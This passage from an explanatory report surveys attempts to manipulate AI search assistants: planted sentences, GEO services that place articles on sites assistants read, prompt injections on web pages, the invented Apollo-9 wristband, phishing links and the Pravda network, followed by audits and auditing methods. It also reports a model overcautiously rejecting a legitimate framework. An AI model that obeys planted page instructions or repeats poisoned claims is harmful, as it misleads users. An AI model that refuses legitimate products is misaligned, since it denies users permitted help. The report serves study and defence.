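When the question closely matched the article and the brand came from the same field, the passage with the brand reached the top ten 82.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini, the most easily influenced of the five models, mentioned the brand in 75.9% of answers after receiving the passage. Multiplying the two rates gives 62.4%, close to the 62.7% that Kriplani measured across all answers. According to an AI grader, 45.3% of answers recommended the brand, even though the article hadn't.

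The passage faced more competition when the questions were broader but about the same field. It reached the top ten 48% of the time, and GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 35.3% of answers. Even that rate is probably higher than it would be on the web, where a passage first has to get into the index and then compete with far more than 1,000 articles.

Human readers often failed to notice the advertising. Eight people reviewed a sample of the rewritten paragraphs and judged the text promotional only 31% of the time. The sample included only 25 paragraphs from this method, but the result suggests that a site's editors might let such a sentence through.

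### Comparing the success rates

The four studies counted different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counted as success | Live web? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | One new page on an empty topic | Planted content or a link to it | Yes | 31% of answers |
| Liu and colleagues (Fudan) | Posts on public sites | A citation of a post | Yes | 32% of answers on ten invented topics |
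| Zhang and colleagues (Cornell Tech) | Text added to one existing page per topic | A mention of an invented name | No | 22–37% of reports |
| Kriplani | One sentence in an article | A mention of an invented brand | No | 18–63% of answers |

The two live-web studies show that publishing a page can influence an AI answer. But they define success generously, since a citation can come with a warning and a link alone may not change the answer's text. The offline studies measure the text more directly, but they assume that the planted words are already in the index.

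### Filtering and source blocking

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. The Cornell Tech researchers blocked eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. Co-STORM didn't search for replacement pages, so the average number it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The average score an AI grader gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the sources were slightly less diverse.

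Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, but the decline they measured is small. They argue that the grader's scores mostly reflect writing quality and would not capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about cancelling a subscription, where other customers may know more than the company admits. Blocking also doesn't stop planted text on sites outside the list.

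A more selective defence is to have a language model check each retrieved page for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the agents' model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. The study didn't measure how much planted text such a check would catch, or how many honest recommendations it would discard.

Filters that need less computing power look for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a sequence of words. Some older attacks used garbled text with very high perplexity. The planted recommendations had slightly lower perplexity than genuine posts, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded the genuine posts first. Even when low perplexity was treated as the warning sign instead, the best of three detectors reached only 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

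The researchers also looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The manipulated reports didn't stand out because the attack had changed only a sentence or two.

Kriplani suggests that assistants could require several independent sources before they recommend an unfamiliar brand, but a data void may have no independent sources.

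### Contested and established facts

Almost every planted claim in these four studies was about something that doesn't exist, so no other page contradicted it and the models had no stored knowledge of the subject. Success on such topics doesn't show that a planted page could make an assistant deny a well-documented fact. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare data voids with well-covered subjects. A fair comparison would have to keep the topic constant, and planting falsehoods about a subject like vaccines would raise ethical problems.

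The Fudan study included one subject with plenty of existing coverage: whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Only three of the ten platforms cited the planted articles. Over the week, 16 answers cited them, about 5% of the answers on that subject, compared with about 39% for the invented concept. Only 3 of the 85 answers the three platforms gave on the subject after first citing an article contained a marker. Existing coverage probably diluted the planted articles, although the questions also differed in other ways. The researchers didn't measure whether any platform changed its position on the debate.

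Other experiments put planted pages in competition with real ones. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten Google results with fabricated pages that promoted a particular product or service, and counted an attack as successful if the assistant recommended that product or service.

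Success depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. In the data-void experiment, the choice of assistant made little difference on average. One reason may be that a careful model can choose a better-supported product when the search results include one, but in a data void it has only the planted page. The studies also used different measures, and a recommendation is a stricter test than a citation.

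On average across 13 models, a single planted page that imitated an authoritative source succeeded 14% of the time, while groups of three pages that seemed to confirm one another succeeded 25–37% of the time. Repeating the same source didn't increase the success rate. Instructions to check sources more carefully lowered it, but not to zero.

Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test on software add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted text. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar will turn users away from legitimate new products as well as products like Ulvexa.

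In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing established facts. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, checked it against authoritative sources, and generated documents that supported it. They placed these documents among the search results of deep-research systems. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when the search results included one.

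Authoritative evidence directly contradicted some of the false conclusions behind that average. Others asserted a method, event or result that had never existed, which is closer to a data void, so the average doesn't mean the systems abandoned well-known facts half the time. The documents in the standard setup also imitated research papers from prestigious institutions, which are harder to dismiss than a seller's website.

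The models could detect the falsehoods when they checked for them. Five models had checked every document beforehand and classified it as misleading, and three of them also ran the research systems that adopted the conclusions. The weakness therefore seems to lie partly in how the systems work, because they collect evidence over many steps and don't always check it before writing. Asking them to verify claims during the research, or having an agent check the finished report, made adoption less common but didn't eliminate it.

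Both studies found that a planted page's position among the results made little difference. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the adoption rate was 66.2% when the false documents came first in the results and 64.5% when they came last. For systems that read the whole first page, which pages the index owner's ranking puts there matters more than their order.

An agent may not check a false page against accurate ones, even when plenty are available. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested this in a simulated web about fictional worlds, so agents could not answer from stored knowledge. With one false article at the top of the results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it had access to thousands of truthful articles and unlimited searches. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%.

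Planted text can make AI answers less accurate even when it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents accurate evidence about a slightly different question, as if someone had asked who won a race in 2024 and found a page about 2023. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. In one set of tests, it fell by 17.3 points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 3.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one of the planted pages in 74 of 100 runs that the researchers examined, while Gemini did so in 2.

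Search results can mislead a model even without an attacker. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's answers about risky medical treatments with and without Google search. When the answer changed, search usually made the agent more accepting of the treatment, often because it had found personal blogs. Anyone measuring an attack on a real subject therefore needs to know how the assistant would have answered with ordinary results, because that answer may already have been wrong.

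Chen et al. and Zhu et al. inserted the false pages directly into the search results. On a well-covered subject, a real attacker would first have to displace pages that already rank well. Among these experiments, only the Fudan question about programmers tested this live, and its low citation rate suggests that it is much harder than getting a page to rank on a subject that few pages cover.

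## Commercial and state-aligned manipulation in practice

Researchers who plant text know who published it and why. Outside experiments, showing manipulation requires evidence both that someone published text to change AI answers and that the answers changed because of it. Most known cases have good evidence for only one of the two.

### The GEO trade

Companies sell GEO openly. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies worldwide and gives a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. In early 2026, Chinese investors' enthusiasm nearly doubled the share prices of some leading GEO companies in a month, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026).

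Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a typical job for a provider paid to get a brand into AI assistants' answers. The provider and the client choose which assistants to target. The provider then lists questions that customers might ask, writes articles to match them, and places the articles on sites that the assistants read. It asks the assistants those questions before and after this work, and the job counts as successful if the brand was missing from the answers before and appears in them afterwards.

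An employee of one provider told the newspaper that the company buys space on trade and local news sites because models give those sites more weight. It uses ordinary accounts on large portals when a news site rejects the text or the client wants a lot of articles cheaply. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on the big platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics are keen buyers because their margins are high and their industry standards are weak.

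An honest company could follow the same steps. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the test is whether the text contains false information, including false praise as well as false attacks. By that standard, a company is optimizing when it publishes real test results for its blood-pressure monitor, but deceiving if it invents a hospital doctor to recommend it. The standard doesn't address hidden advertising, such as when a client pays for a flattering but accurate article and an assistant repeats it as advice to a reader who doesn't know it is an advertisement. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association notes that Chinese advertising law also covers advertisements that people can't recognise as such.

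Some site owners use prompt injections, which are instructions on a web page meant for an AI model instead of a human reader. Google has found pages with instructions for assistants to promote one business over others. These instructions are deceptive even if everything else on the page is true. Google's examples are good evidence that people try this, but they don't show how often it works.

### The invented wristband

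On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster used its annual consumer-rights gala to show how the trade can mislead people. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an e-commerce site and typed in a description of the Apollo-9, a smart wristband that doesn't exist. The program wrote more than ten articles, with made-up customer feedback and a first-place industry rating, and posted two of them through accounts he had prepared.

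Two hours later he asked an AI assistant about the Apollo-9. It praised the wristband's health monitoring, repeated the invented phrases "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life", and recommended it for middle-aged and elderly people. Its source was one of the new articles. According to China Daily, the invented features also included a needle-free blood glucose monitor. Believing that claim could endanger a reader with diabetes.

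China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes the trade as embedding hidden instructions, but the program in Huanqiu's account only published articles. The insider's question also named the product, so the assistant had little else to find. Beijing Youth Daily reports that some assistants included the wristband even when users just asked them to recommend one, which is harder to achieve. It also reports that a little-known liquor brand claimed on small websites that it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and then appeared in several assistants' top-ten lists. If that is accurate, the method can work even in a market with plenty of real coverage.

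The broadcast is strong evidence that an ordinary customer can buy a tool that works, but it showed one success and gave no count of failures, so it is weak evidence of how often such tools work. Other tests had similar results, including the Fudan researchers' $14 purchase. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao describes a reporter who invented a smart water cup called Quanjiade, a pun on "all fake". Within hours, several assistants were recommending it, and they added a false price. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) recounts an English-language case from February 2026, in which a technology journalist claimed on a single page of his own website to be the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and several major search engines repeated the claim.

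All of these people were testing the systems. The evidence that manipulation works for real products is mostly that clients keep paying for it, though it may do little. Wang Sheng, an executive at the state-run People's Daily Online, told Beijing Youth Daily that AI companies filter and weight what they crawl, so a poor promotional article may have no effect even after a crawler collects it.

### Phishing pages

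Phishing pages imitate a real company's site to steal passwords or money. In June 2026 Netcraft, a security company that tracks them, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to find the login pages of large banks and retailers. A typical question was how to access an account online. Of the 20,706 links in the 2,905 answers, about 58 (0.28%) were malicious. They appeared in 1.7% of the answers. Perplexity returned the most malicious links.

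The first link in one Copilot answer went to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Another assistant recommended a fake Kohl's shop to someone who had asked for the official one. A person who wants to log in to a bank will probably click the first link and type a password, so a rate of one in 60 is less tolerable here than it would be for many other kinds of error.

Netcraft's count is good evidence that criminals' pages reach AI answers, but its explanation that criminals are using generative engine optimisation (GEO) is less certain. A fake page that contains a bank's name and the word "login" might be retrieved without any special effort, and Netcraft did not run the same questions through ordinary search for comparison. Netcraft also sells protection against such pages. It supports its explanation by citing a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional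 SEO attacks, while text written specifically for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites* reports a similar warning from Microsoft that attackers are getting chatbots to recommend malicious sites.

In Netcraft's 2025 study, 34% of the sites in the answers did not belong to the brand in the question, mostly because models without web access had made up addresses. A criminal could exploit such an error by registering the address. The 2026 links, by contrast, came from pages that already existed, so cleaner search results would help prevent them.

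### The Pravda network

The best-known state-aligned case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. (It has no connection with the older site Pravda.ru.) The French agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The project inferred that the intended audience was AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

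NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested whether chatbots repeated the network's false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 15 of these claims to ten chatbots, using three prompts for each. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although he had not banned it and it had never been available in Ukraine.

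NewsGuard's own figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that the network had "infected" Western chatbots. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim. About 151 answers repeated a falsehood, so at least 95 of those had no such link. In those cases, the chatbots may have used Pravda without citing it, found the claim in the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, or accepted the premise of the question.

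Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, ten presented the matter as one of "conflicting reports", and only one identified Pravda as a known source of disinformation.

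An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists the Pravda citations by question. The three questions on widely debunked topics, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced none. All 34 came from five narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to three of these five questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it.

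The sample is effectively smaller than it looks, because eight nearly identical answers to one question add little more information than one. Citing Pravda is also different from accepting a falsehood, since Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers without citing Pravda in any of them.

### Why the two audits disagree

In two thirds of its prompts, NewsGuard presented the falsehood as true or asked the chatbot to produce it. If the chatbots had failed on about half of those prompts and none of the neutral ones, the overall failure rate could still have been 33%. NewsGuard did not publish results for each kind of prompt. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no".

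The choice of topics explains less of the difference. Five of the 13 questions used NewsGuard's own claims and received 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, their rate would have been only 13%. The wording, the choice of chatbots and the scoring must therefore account for some of the difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with no more than a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's report may also have changed the chatbots' answers, because by April it was a prominent article on the web explaining that several of these claims were false.

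Alyukov and colleagues argue that grooming would have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of topics. The citations appeared only on obscure ones, so they blame data voids. They add that a network targeting voids would choose obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates nearly everything. This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda can change answers on well-covered subjects, but a weaker one against the idea that flooding works in voids, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them. Lawfare argues that data voids and deliberate grooming both play a part.

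Evidence of intent is mostly indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows the idea was circulating, but NewsGuard doesn't identify him as running Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which would be another reason to publish millions of pages that nobody reads.

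### Audits from 2026

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots, tested in mid-July, debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search, counting a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By the closest equivalent measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than search engines. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they addressed, though they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

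Miller, Perry and Devine's *GEO for Geopolitics*, published by the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that presents itself as a human rights group. According to Miller's summary, the study covered 3,000 answers from five models. Of these, 16.6% served the operation's aims and another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source. The remaining 52% rebutted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about one time in six, but does not accept that Russia had rigged the websites for AI. One sign of rigging the study cited was that 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text. Plenty of ordinary publishers allow that too, so it is weak evidence of intent.

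The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested claims chosen because pro-Kremlin sites promote them and mainstream media ignore them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, a figure that includes answers attributing the claim to someone. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

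| Audit | Systems | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 chatbots | Claims spread by Pravda; neutral, leading and malicious prompts | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 4 chatbots | Neutral yes-or-no questions, some on well-covered topics | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 6 chatbots | Recent claims; neutral and leading questions | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |
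| Demos, 2026 | 5 models | Claims from one sanctioned operation | 3,000 | 16.6% served the operation's aims |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | 2 models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

None of these audits used a sample of the questions people really ask, so their results don't show how often users see such answers. The results are more consistent about where failures occur. Failures are common on obscure claims and leading questions, and rare when someone asks neutrally about a subject journalists have covered.

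Reported payments and leaked documents show the intent of two other campaigns more clearly than traffic figures show Pravda's. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, the Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and the firm built the site. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked unit described creating 200,000 German web pages to influence AI sources. There is less evidence that these campaigns worked, since neither account includes a test of what chatbots then told people.

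### Retrieval or training

Planted text can affect an answer either because the assistant retrieves it or because the developer trained the model on it. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, compares retrieval to giving the model a doctored reference room. Retrieval doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, so the effect can disappear as soon as the search results change. Text absorbed in training is much harder to remove, and the answer may come with no source to check.

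Retrieval is the only plausible explanation in the wristband case, since no developer retrains and releases a model in two hours. It is also the only plausible explanation in the Volnoye case, because Claude cited reports from July 2026. Netcraft's links led to live pages, which also suggests retrieval. In the Pravda case, the answers that cited articles from the preceding weeks must have relied on retrieval, but the many false answers with no Pravda link could have come from either retrieval or training. To test whether training played a role, an auditor would have to switch search off and compare models trained before and after a campaign. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues did this.

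Some evidence suggests that a state can influence stored knowledge in other ways. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. The researchers attribute this to government control of the media. If they are right, the main cause is decades of domestic publishing, which would be hard to match with a network of fake websites. Training can also help. NPR reports research in which models handled false claims much better after fact-checks had entered their training data.

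### Google's spam policy

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of search spam to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Land, the old definition mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. Google called the change a clarification, and PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) likewise reports that it added no new rules. The change followed a BBC investigation into how easily web pages could manipulate AI answers, described in Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026).

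The wording covers only Google Search, so it doesn't obviously apply to the Gemini app. In practice, it may affect much more than Google Search, because other companies' assistants also use Google's results.

Google can easily drop a site that contains nothing but invented wristbands, but it is much harder to act against text planted on Reddit or Wikipedia. Southern (2026) uses the Cornell Tech experiments to make this point in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. In those tests, adding as few as 13 words to a page could get an invented product recommended, according to Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*. Google would have to find those words among millions of sincere recommendations, and even then, demoting the thread would also demote everyone else's comments. Paid articles on real news sites pose the same problem.

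### Moderation by host sites

Host sites can delete a single post or sentence, but their moderators have human readers in mind and may see nothing wrong with a polite product recommendation. They can also be slow to notice coordinated posting. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. An assistant that ignored Pravda could still pick up its claims from Wikipedia or X.

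Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reports that r/poison, a Reddit community devoted to misleading AI models, gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Gray also reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poison write false first-person stories because they expect AI companies to value them.

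In China, the social platform Xiaohongshu and the China Advertising Association were introducing enforcement measures and standards against AI-driven misinformation in March 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026). The internet regulator made "AI data poisoning" a priority of a national campaign. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade was still going on, but providers now advertised "source management" instead of promising to influence answers.

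### Demotion as a form of control

Blocking known propaganda sites, the obvious remedy for state campaigns, did not reduce Claude's agreement with false claims in a small test by the Global Disinformation Index. Blocking 191 sites cut the number of answers for which they turned up from 30 of 34 to one. But 13 answers agreed with the false claim with the blocklist, compared with 10 without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. NewsGuard had predicted this difficulty. The Pravda network copies its stories from elsewhere, so the same claims remain available after its sites are blocked, and it keeps adding new domains.

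Whoever draws up such a list of sites also decides what assistants can tell people about the subjects those sites cover. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That was probably an improvement, but Microsoft could remove the summaries for any question, and most users would never know.

DeepSeek has gone further by ranking its sources in tiers, according to Zhang Dezhi. Government websites, central state media, authoritative institutions and brands' registered official sites are at the top, licensed local and trade media come next, and accounts without a news licence count as high-risk. These tiers would probably have kept the Apollo-9 out of an answer. They would also count against an unlicensed blogger who reported a scandal that state media had ignored. Some Chinese journalists and academics want the internet regulator to issue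 a whitelist of sources that every model should prefer, which would let the government choose the preferred sources for answers about itself.

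## How to audit an index's effect on answers

When an index owner demotes a site, outsiders see only the effects and can easily mistake them for a change in the model or for chance. An auditor can start with only a user account, but has to control more of the process to show that the index caused a change.

### Asking the same question many times

An auditor who asks a model the same question every week can detect a sudden change in its answers but can't tell what caused it, because the developer could have altered the model or its instructions that week.

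An audit needs many answers to each question, because a single answer is far from enough evidence. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Each system got each question 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States. The researchers collected all 60,000 responses within four days in July 2026. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time.

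The standard error of a rate p after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an assistant calls Ulvexa safe in half its answers, ten runs give a 95% margin of about 31 percentage points either way, and 100 runs give about 10. An auditor who ran the question ten times before a demotion and ten times after could easily miss a fall from 50% to 30%.

The right number of runs also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Earlier research recommended eight runs. That was nearly always enough to identify the item an assistant most often put first if that item led by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified that item only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

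Adding questions usually improves an audit's precision more than adding runs. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the variation in stability came from differences between individual questions, and less than 5% from the topic, assistant and country together. Answers were also more stable for questions the researchers had written than for questions from existing collections, so an audit that uses only its own researchers' questions may look more precise than it is.

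### Mapping the citations

With the same access, an auditor can save the links in each answer and compare them between assistants or over time. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Together, the assistants cited 26,266 different sources. Adding up the number of different sources each assistant cited gives 27,264, so at most 998 sources, under 4%, appeared in more than one assistant's answers.

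Differences between the four assistants' citations don't prove that they have separate indices, because an assistant's citations also change when it answers the same question again. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) measured the overlap in cited domains between runs and found a Jaccard similarity of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. A comparison between assistants therefore needs each assistant's overlap between its own runs as a baseline. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, recommends reporting this overlap and sampling different parts of the collection, because some parts are less stable than others.

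Matching an assistant's citations to public search results can point to the wrong supplier, as it did for Copilot. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet through OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces 13 times, then ran the models' search queries on Google and Bing. Although Gemini searches with Google, 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for those queries. An auditor relying on this comparison would have wrongly ruled out Google's index. The study tested small models and covered mostly one market, so the percentage may differ for other models or markets.

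Citations also omit many of the pages a model reads. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten relevant pages and cited five. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers.

Even very different sources can lead to the same answer, as they did for the fish-oil question. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI answers to 331 questions. Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers cited few of the same sites, but their median similarity was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.79 between Google's Chinese and English answers. The score compares embeddings, so two answers that disagree only about whether a supplement is safe could still look very similar, and an auditor who cares about a particular claim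 has to check it directly.

### Publishing a marked page

An auditor with a website can publish a harmless page containing an invented name, as in the planted-text experiments. If the auditor submits the page to one search engine first, or blocks a particular crawler, an answer that repeats the name can show which index supplied it. Solis could test ChatGPT this way because Google had indexed the test page before Bing.

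A marker's absence from an answer is harder to interpret. Perhaps no index included the page, or it ranked too low, or the model received it but didn't use it. Because an invented name has no competing pages, the method can show that information from a web page reaches an answer, but not how much one page influences answers on a subject like vitamin D, where many pages compete.

### Removing one document at a time

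If the auditor controls the results that the model receives, they can delete a page and ask again. This imitates an index owner dropping the page, except that a real index would usually move another page into the gap. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the effect of document d on claim c as:

effect(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

Suppose a model calls Ulvexa safe in 70 of 100 runs with the seller's page and in 20 of 100 without it. The page's effect is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

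Deleting a page also shortens the text and moves later pages up, which can itself change the answer. In a separate experiment by Chen and Koudas, the OpenAI model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first of eight and 43% when it came last. The auditor therefore needs a control that deletes irrelevant text of the same length. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), deleting the correct answer from the supplied text lowered models' scores by 37–65 points out of 100, while the control deletion lowered them by at most 13.

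Removing one document at a time can miss the effect of pages that support each other. If two of the seller's pages make the same claim, the model may call Ulvexa safe just as often after losing either one, so each page's measured effect will be zero. Removing both could change nearly every answer. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports a related pattern with GPT-5.2 and a smaller model. On questions that draw on two documents, removing both did far more damage than removing either one.

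The deletion test is also weak at separating retrieved text from stored knowledge. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used it to classify where six models' answers came from, and it scored only 0.54–0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer instead of making the model choose between them. To find out whether the model used the page, an auditor could change the fact on it, such as the dose, and see if the answer changes too. But the deletion test is the right test for studying an index owner's power, because it measures what would happen if the page disappeared.

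On commercial products, the closest equivalent is a domain filter, which may not work as documented. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* reports one developer's tests, in which OpenAI's allow-list worked once and then failed, and the block-list never worked. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but an auditor should check the returned sources before assuming a site has been excluded.

### Swapping the index

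In a swap test, the same model answers the same questions with results from two indices. The auditor keeps the instructions, the number of searches allowed and the tool for opening pages the same. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which one model answers 500 questions with index A and again with index B:

| | Right with B | Wrong with B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with A** | 240 | 60 |
| **Wrong with A** | 35 | 165 |

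The model gets 300 questions right with A (60%) and 275 with B (55%). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 405 questions where the indices gave the same outcome and looks only at the 95 where they didn't. If neither index were better, those 95 should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is:

(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 ≈ 6.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 6.6 or more about 1% of the time. A's lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 percentage points.

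The 95 questions are 19% of the total, and that share matters as well as the net difference of 5 points. If the split had been 48 to 47, the two indices would have had almost identical accuracy and McNemar's test would have shown no significant difference, but 19% of the answers would still have switched between right and wrong. Someone who asks about one drug sees only that answer, not the average accuracy. Selvam and Ghosh found nearly equal totals for three search suppliers, yet their agent answered only 10 of the 100 questions correctly with all three.

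Even the 19% omits any changes from one wrong answer to another, which may have occurred on some of the 165 questions the model failed both times. An auditor interested in what the model believes should count those changes too.

On the other hand, some of the 95 answers would have changed if the auditor had simply run index A twice. A swap test therefore needs repeat runs with each index. The formula that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use to compare assistants also works here:

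swap effect = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Each s is the share of questions with the same outcome in two runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two runs with A agree on 90% of questions, two runs with B agree on 88%, and a run with A agrees with a run with B on 81%. The swap effect is the average of the first two figures minus the third, or 0.89 − 0.81 = 0.08. About 8 of the 19 percentage points of disagreement between A and B are due to the swap, and the other 11 are ordinary variation between runs.

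Selvam and Ghosh tested their suppliers one after another over about two hours, so any change on the web during that time could look like a difference between suppliers. Alternating suppliers question by question avoids this problem. The auditor should run one test with equal amounts of text from each supplier and another with the text each supplier normally sends. The second test shows what a developer would get from switching.

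Anyone who can pay for two search APIs and a model can run this test, but the result describes the auditor's own system. Only OpenAI can change ChatGPT's search supplier while keeping everything else the same. Rudzki found an experiment that tested OpenAI's product index against scraped results, so OpenAI seems to run such experiments, but it hasn't published how they affect answers.

### The FACTS benchmark

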